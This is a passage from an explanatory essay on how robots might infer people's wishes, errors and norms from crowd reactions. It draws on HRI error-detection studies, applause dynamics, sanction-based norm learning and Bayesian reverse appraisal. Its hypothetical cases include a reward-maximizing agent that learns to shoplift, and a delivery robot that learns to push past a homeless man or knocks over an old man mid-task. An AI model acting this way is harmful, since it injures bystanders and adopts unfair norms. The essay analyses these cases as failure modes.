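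The two columns can't be compared that way. The first is a share of errors, and people's initial reactions to these lasted 9.48 seconds on average. The second is a share of whole interactions, which lasted 5.43 minutes on average, so people had far more time to smile or look shocked. A true *likelihood ratio* divides the probability of a signal when there has been an error by its probability when there hasn't, over equal lengths of time.

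The difference in length could obscure a real pattern in the smiles. Five minutes contains thirty 10-second stretches. If people had a 3% chance of smiling in each stretch, independently of the others, about 60% of interactions would still include a smile. Smiles could therefore be much more concentrated around errors than the table suggests, but the published percentages aren't enough to tell whether they were.

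Nobody grimaced except at an error, but 39 interactions are too few to show that people never grimace at other times. People grimaced at only 9 of the 43 errors, so a robot that relied on grimaces to detect errors would miss most of them.

### Reacting to what people expected

Seven people in the hallway came back to use the robot again, and three of them reacted because it succeeded at a step it had got wrong on an earlier visit. One said "oh it worked this time". Another leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs-up. A robot with no record of the earlier visit would misread these reactions as enthusiasm for the ordinary act of picking up a capsule.

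Some participants also mistook correct behaviour for errors when the robot gripped cups tightly to avoid dropping them, pulled hard on the capsule dispenser, or took two cups at a time so that a full one would not be too hot to hold. Others made mistakes without realizing it while trying to help the robot, then blamed the robot for the results.

Stiber and colleagues attribute such reactions to a mismatch between what a person expects and what the robot does. This fits the errors, the surprising successes and the doubled cups. A reaction can therefore reveal a person's false expectation as easily as a fault in the robot. If the two cups puzzle people, the robot might do better to explain the second cup than to stop using it.

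A lack of reaction is ambiguous too. In 6 of the 13 interactions with more than one error, participants disengaged, for instance by looking at their phones or walking away. A robot that took their silence for satisfaction would have been wrong. Knox and Stone's program avoids this mistake by not updating when it receives no feedback, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

### People in groups

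People in groups told the robot much more than people on their own, mostly by talking to each other. Stiber and colleagues counted speech as *volunteered information* if it did more than signal that an error had happened, for example by describing the problem or guessing its cause. Groups volunteered information about 22 of 23 errors (95.65%), compared with 3 of 20 (15.00%) for people on their own. One participant guessed that the machine had not pressed hard enough to puncture the capsule, which is information a robot could have used.

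Groups also talked more about things unrelated to the robot. They spoke 4.18 irrelevant sentences per minute, compared with 0.10 for people on their own. They volunteered information about the robot or its task in 2.81 sentences per minute, compared with 0.20. So a group gives the robot about fourteen times as much useful speech per minute, but the robot has to pick it out from even more unrelated conversation.

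People in a group also react to each other. One person laughs at the robot, a friend laughs at the laugh, and a third turns round to see what is going on. The last two reactions are about other people, even though the robot started them. They would also come later than the first, which makes any method based on delay less reliable.

### Using gaze, the scene and the robot's log

Stiber and colleagues suggest several ways to work out what people are reacting to. A robot could use people's gaze to infer where their attention was, and check the scene for other possible causes, such as passers-by. It could give more weight to reactions that several people share, although people who copy each other do not provide independent evidence. It might also need separate models for groups and individuals.

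The coffee-robot study did not test any of these remedies. Stiber and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which adding context improved performance, but people in a laboratory cannot easily walk away or get absorbed in their phones. How much the remedies would help in a hallway or a station is unknown.

An example with invented numbers shows why gaze could help. Suppose a woman gasps, and the robot assigns a 50% probability to each of two causes, the arm and the departure board. Its camera shows that she was looking at the board. If people who gasp at the board are looking at it 80% of the time, and people who gasp at the arm are looking at the board 10% of the time, the probability that she gasped at the board rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%.

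The gain depends on those two percentages, which somebody would have to measure in a real station. Gaze can mislead because people glance at a friend to share a joke about the robot or turn away from something unpleasant. In the hallway, people looked away during their reactions to 23% of the errors. The camera also needs a clear view of people's eyes, but phones often hid participants' faces.

The robot's own log could help in other ways. It records when each action began and ended, which the delay formula needs, and it could connect late reactions to early causes. If the log shows that the gripper was empty when the robot tried to load the capsule, that explains the complaint about hot water better than the button the robot has just pressed. When someone cheers for a capsule that the robot dropped last time, a log that covers previous visits would show the earlier drop.

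But a log contains only what the robot's sensors and software can detect. The coffee robot could not recognize when people were helping it, so its log would not have shown that a participant had put something in the wrong place. The delivery robot's log would have no record of the departure board unless someone had connected the robot to the station's timetable.

### How well software detects errors

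A robot may not need to identify the exact cause of a reaction if it only has to detect that something has gone wrong. Researchers have collected several datasets to test whether software can do this from people's behaviour.

For *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (Bremers, Parreira and colleagues, 2023), participants watched 46 short videos while their webcams recorded them. Forty videos showed people or robots failing, and six showed a task going well. The dataset contains 2,452 recordings of 54 people. The same failure made some people laugh and others look worried, while some showed no reaction. When a failure was predictable, such as when a robot shook before it fell, some people reacted before the failure happened.

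The researchers trained a small neural network to classify single frames from these recordings. They measured its success with the *F1 score*, which combines the share of real cases that the network finds with the share of its reports that are correct. A perfect score is 100%. The network scored about 90% to 95%, depending on how the researchers labelled the frames.

However, frames from the same people appeared in both the training data and the test data. The network could therefore learn what each person looked like when calm, which a robot in a station could not do for strangers. The recordings were also cleaner than a robot would be likely to get. The researchers excluded 55 of their 109 recruits, either for reacting to too few failure videos or for problems such as poor lighting or bad positioning.

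*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, the third in a series of competitions in detecting robot errors from people's behaviour. The organizers used 1,645 recordings of 45 people from the BAD dataset and kept nine of those people out of the training data. Their own system, the baseline for competitors to beat, had to classify recordings of those nine people by whether they were watching a failure or a success.

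The baseline scored 0.502 on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two answers. Its F1 was 0.892 for failures but only 0.113 for successes. Since 87% of the test clips showed people watching failures, a program that always answered "failure" would be right 87% of the time and have a macro F1 of 0.46, only slightly below the baseline's.

The fall from about 95% to about 50% is a good reason not to expect the higher figure in a station, but it doesn't measure only how much harder strangers are. The two tests also differed in other ways. For instance, the first scored single frames and the second scored whole clips.

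A second part of the competition was about anticipation. Twenty-nine people watched videos that stopped before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well or badly. The software had to infer each person's prediction from about two seconds of video of their face. The baseline's AUC was 0.564, which is roughly the probability that it scores a random clip of someone expecting a bad outcome higher than a random clip of someone expecting a good one. Guessing would give 0.5. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the baseline in at least one part of the competition. Parreira and colleagues do not report the teams' scores.

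Conversation gives software more information, but the results so far are modest. The first competition, *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (2024), used sessions with a robot that coached people on their well-being. The second, *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025), provided about 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. The software received facial movements, head position, vocal features and transcribed speech.

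Cao and colleagues count an error from the system's perspective when the robot doesn't behave as its designers intended, such as when it interrupts the user. They count an error from the user's perspective when the robot doesn't behave as the user expected, and they identified these by looking for moments when users interrupted to correct it. The dataset has 414 errors of the first kind and 224 of the second.

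| Baseline on people it had not seen | Errors detected | False alarms | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's perspective | 39.54% | 163 | 0.24 |
| User's perspective | 29.03% | 97 | 0.13 |

These figures imply that the software found about 34 of 86 system errors, and that only about one in six of its alarms was correct. For user errors, it found about 9 of 31, and about one in twelve alarms was correct. The paper's text gives an F1 of 0.29 for user errors, but 0.13 fits the other figures. Two teams beat both baselines, but the organizers' paper again doesn't give their scores.

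The same software was 97% accurate at detecting whether short stretches of conversation contained a user error. Only about 3% of the stretches in the dataset did, so a program that never reported an error would be about as accurate. False alarms matter too, because a robot that stopped to apologize at each one would be tiring to talk to.

### Detecting an error and knowing what people wanted

Even a perfect detector would predict only what its training labels record. The labels for the BAD recordings record whether the video showed a failure, but not whether the viewer minded or what they would have liked to happen instead. The designers of the delivery robot would presumably count the catch as correct behaviour, so a detector trained on system errors would be right to report no error even if the crowd hated the swing of the arm.

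A detector of user errors comes closer to the crowd's view, but it can still confuse a bad outcome with an unexpected one. People can be surprised by a success, as Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) found in *RFM-HRI*. They built a robot from a crash cart, the trolley in which hospitals keep emergency supplies, and had it guide 41 people to items in its drawers. A nearby operator controlled the robot, but participants believed it was working by itself. Most participants completed five trials, four of which included a deliberate failure.

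Participants later named their main emotion in each trial. After successes, they most often named surprise, at 30.6% (11 of 36 trials), followed by relief, at 25.0%. After failures, they most often named confusion, at 30.7%, and annoyance, at 26.1%. Surprise was the main emotion in only 8 of the 153 failures, perhaps because participants had seen the robot fail so often that they no longer expected it to succeed.

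Surprise was about six times as likely after a success as after a failure (30.6% against 5.2%). The likelihood ratio is valid here because both percentages are shares of single trials. But failures were much more common, so only 11 of the 19 surprised answers (58%) came from successes. In the hallway, shocked expressions mostly accompanied errors. One study asked people what they felt and the other coded their faces, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, a robot that learned what surprise means in one setting could easily misread it in the other.

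Batra and colleagues also asked people what they would have preferred the robot to do after each failure, and most choices involved the robot saying something. The right thing to say depends on the failure. In some trials the robot told people to open a drawer without saying which one, and in others it directed them to the wrong drawer. People often responded to both with confusion, but they needed the drawer number in the first case and a retraction of the wrong number in the second.

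## How much a crowd's shared reaction proves

Suppose fifty people in the concourse gasp as the arm swings past the child. If fifty people had each watched a recording alone and given an opinion, their judgments would be far better evidence than one person's. The fifty gasps add less, because the people in the concourse saw the arm from much the same side and heard each other, and some may have gasped only because the person next to them did. If the angle made the arm look closer to the child than it was, nearly everyone made the same mistake.

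### Fifty gasps may be worth five

Suppose the robot wants to know how many people would object to the arm if each of them judged it alone. Each gasp is a rough guide to that. The correlation ρ measures how far people's reactions to the same event err together, from 0 (independently) to 1 (all alike). If σ² is the variance of one person's reaction, the average of n reactions has a variance of (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ), a formula that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies to people's preference ratings. Independent reactions would give σ²/n. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent people whose average would be as reliable as the crowd's:

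n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 50 and ρ = 0.2, this is 50/10.8, or about 4.6. With ρ = 0.5, it is 50/25.5, or about 2. The correlations in the table are only illustrations.

| Correlation ρ | 10 people | 50 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 19.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A bigger crowd soon stops helping because, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out, the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

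The formula assumes that the reactions of every pair of people are equally correlated. According to the derivation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), it is an approximation when the correlations differ. In a station, a family standing together will probably react more alike than strangers at opposite ends of the hall. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI models that judge text. Nine models from seven model families counted for about as much as two independent judges, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.4.

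The effective number also measures only how reliable an average is, and a majority's reliability can differ. *The Phases of Hierarchy* illustrates this with a simple model in which, with probability ρ, everyone copies one person, and otherwise everyone reacts independently. Suppose ρ is 0.2 and each of the fifty people, judging alone, would be right about the arm 60% of the time. The majority is then right about 92% of the time when people react independently, counting a tie as half right, and 60% of the time when they copy. Overall, it is right about 86% of the time, compared with 68% for a majority of five independent people.

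In this model, where people either all judge independently or all copy one person, a robot should trust a unanimous crowd less than a split one. Fifty independent people who are each right 60% of the time would almost never all agree, so a unanimous crowd has almost certainly copied one person and is still right only 60% of the time. If the crowd splits 30 to 20, its members judged independently, and the majority is right about 98% of the time. Real crowds don't copy so uniformly, and people might well all agree without copying if the danger was obvious. But the robot still needs some idea of how a unanimous gasp spread to judge how strong the evidence is.

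### How applause spreads

In *The dynamics of audience applause*, Mann, Faria and colleagues (2013) measured how this kind of spreading happens in applause. They filmed 107 students at the University of Leeds in six groups of 13 to 20, and each group heard two seven-minute talks about biology. On average, the first person started clapping 2.1 seconds after the talk ended, the last person started 2.9 seconds later, and the applause lasted 6.1 seconds from the first clap to the last.

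The researchers compared several explanations of when people started clapping, including that each student decided independently, copied the people in the next seats, or responded to how much of the room was already clapping. The last explanation fitted best. A student's rate of starting was about 2.15 per second multiplied by the share of the audience already clapping. A silent student therefore has roughly a 10% chance of starting within the next second if one person in twenty is clapping, and about a 66% chance if half the room is. It made no difference whether the clappers were sitting nearby, probably because students were responding to the overall noise.

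People also copied each other when they stopped clapping. Mann and colleagues then simulated 10,000 rounds of applause by an audience of twenty, with the same settings each time. Most rounds had between 9 and 15 claps per person, but some had more than 30. A robot that treated the length of applause as a score could therefore give very different scores to equally good performances.

The researchers had told the students to applaud, so the experiment shows how clapping spreads among people who intend to clap, but little about how they decide whether a talk deserves applause. Gasps may also spread differently because they are quicker and less deliberate. People who gasp within about a fifth of a second of each other have had almost no time to copy one another. A robot that could separate individual voices might therefore give the earliest gasps more weight.

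That would not correct for a misleading view that everyone shared, and it could favour people who gasp easily. Students who clapped early after the first talk tended to clap early after the second (the median correlation between the orders in which they started was 0.53), so willingness to clap seems to be partly a personal trait, and willingness to gasp may be too.

### What agreement can rule out

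Agreement still helps the robot distinguish a shared cause from one person's private distraction. A woman who gasps alone may have read bad news on her phone. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of gasping at their phone in any given second. The chance that two particular people who cannot hear each other both do so in that second is one in a million. If people at opposite ends of the hall gasp together, they almost certainly reacted to something public, though it could have been the departure board.

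*Candidate Performance and Observable Audience Response*, a study of a 2016 U.S. presidential debate, likewise describes applause, laughter and booing as almost automatic and highly contagious, but still treats them as evidence of how strongly an audience connects with a candidate. Groups can also provide better evidence by talking, as the people around the coffee robot did when they described what had gone wrong.

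### Whom the average leaves out

Suppose the robot scores approval as +1 and disapproval as −1. Forty-nine onlookers are impressed by the catch, and the child's father is appalled. The average is 0.96, so his objection lowers it by only 0.04. Yet he is the only one of the fifty whose child was under the arm. He may also know something the others don't, for example, that his daughter is recovering from an operation and must not be knocked.

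The father's reaction would have to count more than 49 times as much as each onlooker's to outweigh all of theirs combined. The robot's designers cannot derive that weight from statistics, so they have to decide how much more a parent's judgment should count, and on which questions. His view of how close a machine may come to his daughter's face deserves a lot of weight, but his opinion on whether the suitcase would have missed her deserves much less if he was looking the other way.

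An average can hide other people's judgments too. A woman in a wheelchair, whose head is only slightly higher than the child's, has more reason than most to care how low the arm swings. The man behind the pillar saw the arm but not the suitcase, and a blind passenger heard only a clang. Some people keep quiet because they are shy or on the phone. If the robot averages only the reactions it can hear, it leaves the quiet people out, but it can't count their silence as approval.

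The robot could instead track how reactions are distributed. An average of 0.2 might mean that everyone was mildly pleased, or that 60% were delighted and 40% were horrified. *Video2Reaction* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset that pairs more than 10,000 short film clips with the range of emotions viewers expressed on social media. The best model tested scored 77% on a measure of how well it predicted the dominant reactions. A distribution would show the delivery robot that some people objected, but not that one of them was the child's father. Social media data also leave out viewers who post nothing.

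### What people like and what they expect of each other

Even if the robot knew exactly what everyone in the station liked, it might not know their norms. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* defines a norm as an instruction to do or avoid something in a given context, which enough people in a community both follow and demand that others follow. Queuing for coffee is a norm, while putting milk in it is only a common preference, because people don't demand that others do it. People in the concourse might enjoy watching the catch and still expect strangers, including machines, not to reach for other people's children.

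Watching what people usually do reveals only some of their norms, because there is nothing to see when everyone obeys a prohibition. A robot could watch the station for a year without seeing anyone pick up a stranger's child, and still not know whether people forbid it or have no reason to do it. It would learn more from seeing how others respond when someone breaks the rule.

Matthias Scheutz, who runs a human-robot interaction laboratory at Tufts University, thinks robot designers should aim for norms rather than values. In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*, he argues for the term "norm alignment" instead of "value alignment" because machines have no values of their own. He gives the example that opening an umbrella over his head in a meeting would break a social norm without violating anyone's values.

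Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, criticize *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. They imagine a shop selling a trinket for $30 that is worth $60 to an agent. The agent gets a net reward of 30 for buying it, or 60 for stealing it, minus a penalty of 100 if caught. An agent that maximizes its reward will steal if the chance of being caught is below about 30%, and a second agent that infers its goals from the first will learn to shoplift too. Arnold and colleagues conclude that machines need explicit legal and moral principles that people can inspect and correct.

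### Learning rules from public disapproval

A *sanction* is an act that conveys social approval or disapproval. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) emphasizes that a sanction teaches everyone who sees it or hears about it, as well as the person it is aimed at. A robot could learn not to block a doorway by watching someone else get told off for it.

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes simulated agents that learn in this way. In one game, the agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. A colour grows faster as it takes up more of the field, so everyone benefits if they all plant the same one. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Any agent can punish a nearby agent by zapping it with a beam.

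Whenever one agent has a chance to zap another, a public record stores what the first agent saw and whether it zapped the other. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier to predict whether the group would punish the behaviour in view. The agent then gets a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it doesn't.

Groups of these agents were more likely to settle on one colour than agents without the classifier, and they earned more overall. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, agents also did better with the public record than when they learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves. But some groups in the berry game settled on blue, which nobody preferred, because the agents had copied and reinforced an early pattern that arose by chance.

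The delivery robot would have a harder task than the agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' study, which assumes that every agent knows which acts are sanctions. The researchers acknowledge that real signals are less clear, since drivers honk both to criticize other drivers and to warn them of danger. A gasp is at least as ambiguous. The agents also assume that anyone who could punish an act but doesn't approves of it, which a robot in a station could not safely assume.

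People may also disapprove of the robot without having any rule in mind. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, unexpected events tend to cause unpleasant arousal, which makes people less friendly towards whoever caused it. So people might scowl at the robot's arm because they have never seen a robot arm before. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that customs about how to punish also vary a lot between societies. A robot that moved to another country might therefore have to relearn what counts as a rebuke.

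### Why harmless "silly rules" matter

People enforce some rules that have no obvious benefit. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule "silly" if following it gives nobody else a direct material benefit, though it may mean a great deal to the people who follow it. Its example comes from research on the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend hours each day making and repairing arrows, and they smoke every part of them, including the feathers. On nine trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. Others mock the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers. An AI system that learned only which steps make an arrow fly would break the group's rules.

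Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used simulations to show how silly rules can help a group. Each group had 100 members, and belonging was worthwhile only if more than half would punish rule-breakers. Members had to learn from experience how many would. Silly rules gave them more chances to find out, with less at stake.

In one test, 60% of members were willing to punish, but members were unsure at first how many would. When signaling this willingness was only a small burden, about 75% of the groups in which silly rules governed nine out of ten interactions survived 250 time steps, with an average of about 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members, even if they survived. When only 40% were willing to punish, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. But when members already had a good idea of how many would punish, silly rules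 were only a burden.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that had to learn how to punish. The agents collected berries worth 4 points each. One type was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, every further berry was worth only 1 point to that agent. The delay made it hard for agents to connect the poisoning with the berry that caused it, which is another credit-assignment problem.

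A taboo on the poisonous berry helped the agents. The game marked any agent that broke the taboo, and another agent could then gain 15 points by punishing it. When the researchers added a second taboo, on a harmless berry, agents learned faster and more reliably to punish violations and obey the taboos, and they got better results in the middle stages of training. The researchers had expected this because the extra taboo gives agents more practice at punishing. But the game marked the rule-breakers, so the experiment doesn't show that agents could work out the rules from each other's reactions.

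A robot that learns rules from people's disapproval also needs to learn which rules matter most. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI system might treat every rule it sees people enforce as equally important. Suppose passengers scold a delivery robot as sharply for losing its ceremonial sash as for bumping into a child. A robot that gave both rules the same weight might stop to straighten its sash instead of catching a falling suitcase.

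### How well current models learn norms

Recent tests suggest that language models are poor at learning unfamiliar norms, even when the sanctions are clear. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model control a newcomer to a simulated place, such as a café or a clothes shop, where other agents are subject to a hidden rule. There are 50 such rules, including which door to use and what shape a queue should take. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule by acting and watching, and then has to complete new tasks without breaking it.

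The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best one completed the whole task without a violation in 55.3% of tests. This is low, given how much easier the test is than a real station. A red X immediately marked offenders, so the models did not have to interpret a gasp or work out whom it was aimed at.

Models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves, but they made little use of the sanctions that others received. Training improved this very little. A robot with the same weakness would have to break most rules itself before it could learn them, which would be unsafe for a rule such as keeping its arm away from a child's head.

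In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can distinguish a norm from a habit. In their experiment, a newcomer joined a group of language models that were discussing difficult exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden rule, such as including a particular symbol. Otherwise they replied "No response", without explaining what was wrong. Some group members also had personal habits that nobody enforced.

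Newcomers often copied the habits along with the rule. Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and gave group members habits that used up many of those words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a drawback, but the models kept copying the habits. Even with the strongest model helping to infer the rule, the newcomer's task performance and how often it followed the rule both fell by more than half.

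Both tests used arbitrary rules so that models could not rely on what they already knew. They therefore don't measure how well a model would follow familiar norms, such as not grabbing a stranger's child. Their results are more relevant to local customs that no training data describes.

### When the crowd enforces a bad norm

A robot that learned norms perfectly could still behave badly. Suppose passengers grumble whenever a delivery robot waits for a homeless man to move his blankets, and smile when it pushes past him. Their reactions are public and consistent, so the robot would learn to push past him.

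Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their agents might settle on harmful or deeply unfair norms in some settings. Norms also change, and *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots that are slow to discard outdated norms could keep those norms going. A robot trained on last year's reactions might still push past the man after most passengers had come to think it cruel.

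Scheutz proposes giving robots built-in principles, such as obeying the law, not stealing and being polite, and letting them learn local norms on top of these. This could protect the man if one of the principles covers his case and the robot cannot unlearn it from the passengers' reactions. But someone has to choose the principles and decide how they apply. For example, "be polite" does not settle whether the robot should wait for the man or hurry for the passengers behind it.

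## Inferring beliefs and wishes from a reaction

Passengers who smile as the robot pushes past the homeless man may want him gone, or they may not have seen him and be glad to be moving again. The robot should draw a different conclusion in each case, but the smiles look the same, so it has to consider what the passengers wanted and what they thought was happening.

A robot can infer beliefs and wishes from a reaction by running an appraisal model backwards. The model makes assumptions about how wishes, expectations and outcomes produce emotions. For example, someone who wants the child to be safe, expects the suitcase to hit her and then sees the robot catch it will probably feel relieved. To run the model backwards, the robot starts from the reaction it recorded and works out which wishes and beliefs would make that reaction likely.

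### Bayes' rule in the concourse

Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation:

P(w, b | r, o) = P(r | w, b, o) × P(w, b) / P(r | o)

Here w is what a person wants, b is what she believes or expects, o is the outcome and r is her reaction. The terms mean the following:

- P(w, b) is the *prior*, the probability that the robot gave to those wishes and beliefs before anyone reacted.
- P(r | w, b, o) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a person with those wishes and beliefs would react to the outcome in this way. This is the robot's reaction model, expressed in numbers.
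- P(r | o) is the overall probability of the reaction. The robot gets it by multiplying prior by likelihood for every combination of wishes and beliefs and adding up the results.
- P(w, b | r, o) is the *posterior*, the probability of those wishes and beliefs now that the robot has seen the reaction.

Ong and colleagues write reverse appraisal in much the same form, with an emotion in place of the reaction.

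The table applies the rule to the suitcase, using invented numbers. For simplicity, it groups all the possible wishes and beliefs into three explanations. The robot updates once when people gasp and again when they applaud.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of a gasp | After the gasp | Probability of applause | After the applause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People approved of the catch | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
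| People disapproved of it | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Something else caused the reaction | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

For the gasp, multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.24, 0.18 and 0.09. These add up to 0.51, so the probability of approval is 0.24/0.51, or about 0.47. (The last column adds up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.)

The gasp raises the probability of approval from 0.40 to 0.47, but only by making it less likely that people were reacting to something else. It doesn't help the robot tell whether they liked the catch. The odds of approval against disapproval stay at 4 to 3 because the robot assumed that people would gasp equally often in both cases.

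Applause is 25 times as likely if people approved as if they disapproved (0.5 against 0.02), so it raises the odds of approval to about 33 to 1. Even a robot that started with a probability of only 0.1 for approval and 0.6 for disapproval would end up at 0.72 for approval. The crowd's behavior after the gasp is therefore much better evidence than the gasp itself, and a robot that saves only the clip of the gasp loses most of the evidence.

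With the same numbers, the probability of approval falls from 47% to 31% if nobody claps. This assumes that approving crowds applaud half the time, which seems high for a railway station. If they applauded only 5% of the time, silence would leave the probability at about 47%.

The result also depends on how often people clap when they disapprove. Some may applaud because the child is safe, even though they thought the arm was reckless. If disapproving crowds clapped 20% of the time instead of 2%, applause would raise the probability of approval only to 75%. Because clapping spreads through a crowd, the robot should make this update once for the whole round of applause, not once for each person clapping.

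### Where the numbers could come from

The robot would need realistic likelihoods, and one way to get them is to ask people. Wu, Baker and colleagues (2017) did this in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, using a story about a woman, Grace. She learns that a plane has crashed on a route that her coworker John often flies. Grace wants John either to live or to die, and she believes he was either on that plane or on a safe one. John then turns out to be alive or dead, and a photograph shows Grace's reaction.

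In the first experiment, 57 people rated how plausible each combination of wish and belief was. Another 45 rated how plausible each facial expression would be, given Grace's wish, her belief and what had happened to John. The researchers used the first set of ratings as the prior and the second as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. They compared the results with the judgments of 52 other people, who saw only the outcome and Grace's face and inferred what she had wanted and believed.

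Later experiments gave participants more evidence. Some also saw Grace's face while she was expecting an outcome but did not yet know it. Others read a different story, in which Grace puts a white powder in John's coffee, believing it to be either sugar or poison. With all this evidence, the rule becomes

P(b, w | a, o, r₀, r₁) ∝ P(r₁ | b, w, a, o) × P(r₀ | b, w, a) × P(a | b, w) × P(b, w)

where a is what Grace did, r₀ is her expression before she knew the outcome and r₁ is her expression afterwards. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Each new piece of evidence adds a factor.

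| Evidence besides the outcome | What participants could infer | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Her face afterwards | Her wish, but usually not her belief | 0.954 |
| Her face before and afterwards | Both | 0.953 |
| Her action and her face afterwards | Both, if the action suited her wish and belief; otherwise only her wish | 0.985 |
| Her action and her face before and afterwards | Both, if the action suited her wish and belief; otherwise usually not both | 0.950 |

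The earlier expression helped because a change from happy to unhappy, or the reverse, suggests that the outcome wasn't what Grace expected. In the concourse, a woman who looks horrified as the suitcase falls and smiles after the catch probably saw what was about to happen. If she looks calm until the arm moves and horrified afterwards, she may have seen only the arm. To tell these cases apart, the robot would need to have recorded her face before it moved.

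An action helped participants when it fitted the rest of the story, but it could also mislead them. In one version, Grace wants John to live, believes the powder is poison and puts it in his coffee anyway. John survives, and she looks pleased and surprised. Participants who saw only this last expression correctly inferred that she wanted him to live, but thought she had believed the powder was sugar. That guess is sensible, since people rarely poison someone they want to keep alive, but it would be wrong if somebody had forced her.

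Wu and colleagues also tested simpler explanations. When they removed Grace's expressions from the Bayesian model, its correlation with people's judgments fell to between 0.085 and 0.528, depending on the experiment. They then trained a statistical model to predict the judgments directly from features of the scene, such as what happened to John and how happy Grace looked. On conditions left out of its training, its median correlation was 0.583, compared with 0.957 for the Bayesian model. This suggests that people reason about what caused a reaction instead of just matching expressions to wishes.

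The high correlations show that one group's inferences were consistent with other groups' ideas about how Grace would react, but not that people can read the minds of real strangers. Grace is fictional, and participants chose from only four combinations of wish and belief. Her wishes were also fairly easy to infer because most of her expressions, unlike many gasps, were clearly positive or negative.

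### Reactions that depend on more than the outcome

The robot also needs to consider the right wishes. If it assumes that people care only whether the suitcase hits the child, it can't explain why a crowd is appalled after the robot knocks over an old man on its way to catch the suitcase. It would expect approval because the child is safe, and might conclude that people were upset about the departure board.

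Houlihan and colleagues measured how much such additional concerns matter when people predict emotions. They used a British television game in which two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Observers saw both players' choices and the size of the pot. Without seeing one player's reaction, they then predicted how strongly that player would feel each of 20 emotions.

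The researchers built a model that makes the same predictions in three steps. It first infers a player's wishes and expectations from his choice to split or steal. The wishes include winning money, not ending up worse off than the other player, not taking more than a fair share, and having a good reputation. The model then calculates how he would appraise the outcome, including how it compares with what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. Finally, it converts these appraisals into emotions, using a formula fitted to the predictions of 554 observers.

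Houlihan and colleagues tested the model against predictions by another 1,512 observers, who also saw a photograph and a short description of each player. They measured agreement with a concordance coefficient, where 1 means a perfect match.

| Version of the model | Agreement with observers |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 |
| Without inferring wishes and expectations from the player's choice | 0.762 |
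| With money as the only thing players care about | 0.663 |

The money-only model did worst partly because it could not account for emotions such as guilt and envy. It also accounted poorly for joy. For a pot of a given size, observers expected players who split the money to feel about as much joy as players who stole all of it, even though those who stole won twice as much.

The full model was much worse at predicting how the descriptions would change observers' predictions for particular players. Its agreement on these differences was 0.439, and observers often disagreed with each other about them. So a robot may be able to estimate how people in general would react to a catch but still misjudge how the child's father would react.

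This experiment goes from an event to an emotion, the reverse of the robot's main problem. But the robot also needs to predict reactions to events before it can use Bayes' rule. As with Grace, the researchers tested whether the model agreed with observers, not whether the observers were right about what players felt.

### How children learn from reactions

Infants who meet something unfamiliar often look at a nearby adult's face before deciding how to treat it. Psychologists call this *social referencing*. The robot's task is similar, but the infant's is usually easier. She can look where the adult is looking, she often knows the adult well, and the adult can repeat the expression or pick her up if she misunderstands.

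Children take time to learn what reactions reveal about other people's wishes. In earlier research that Wu and colleagues review, 14-month-olds did not use a person's expressions to work out that she liked a food they disliked, but 18-month-olds did. By the age of two, children could say whether a person was looking at something she wanted. A robot that assumes everyone wants what its designers want has much the same limitation as the 14-month-olds.

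Children seem to learn to infer beliefs from emotional reactions later than they learn to infer desires. In *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, Wu and Schulz (2017) studied 122 children with an average age of five. When a character's expression was positive both before and after an outcome, or negative both times, the children could infer what she wanted, but not consistently what she had believed. When her expression changed from positive to negative or the reverse, older children could infer both.

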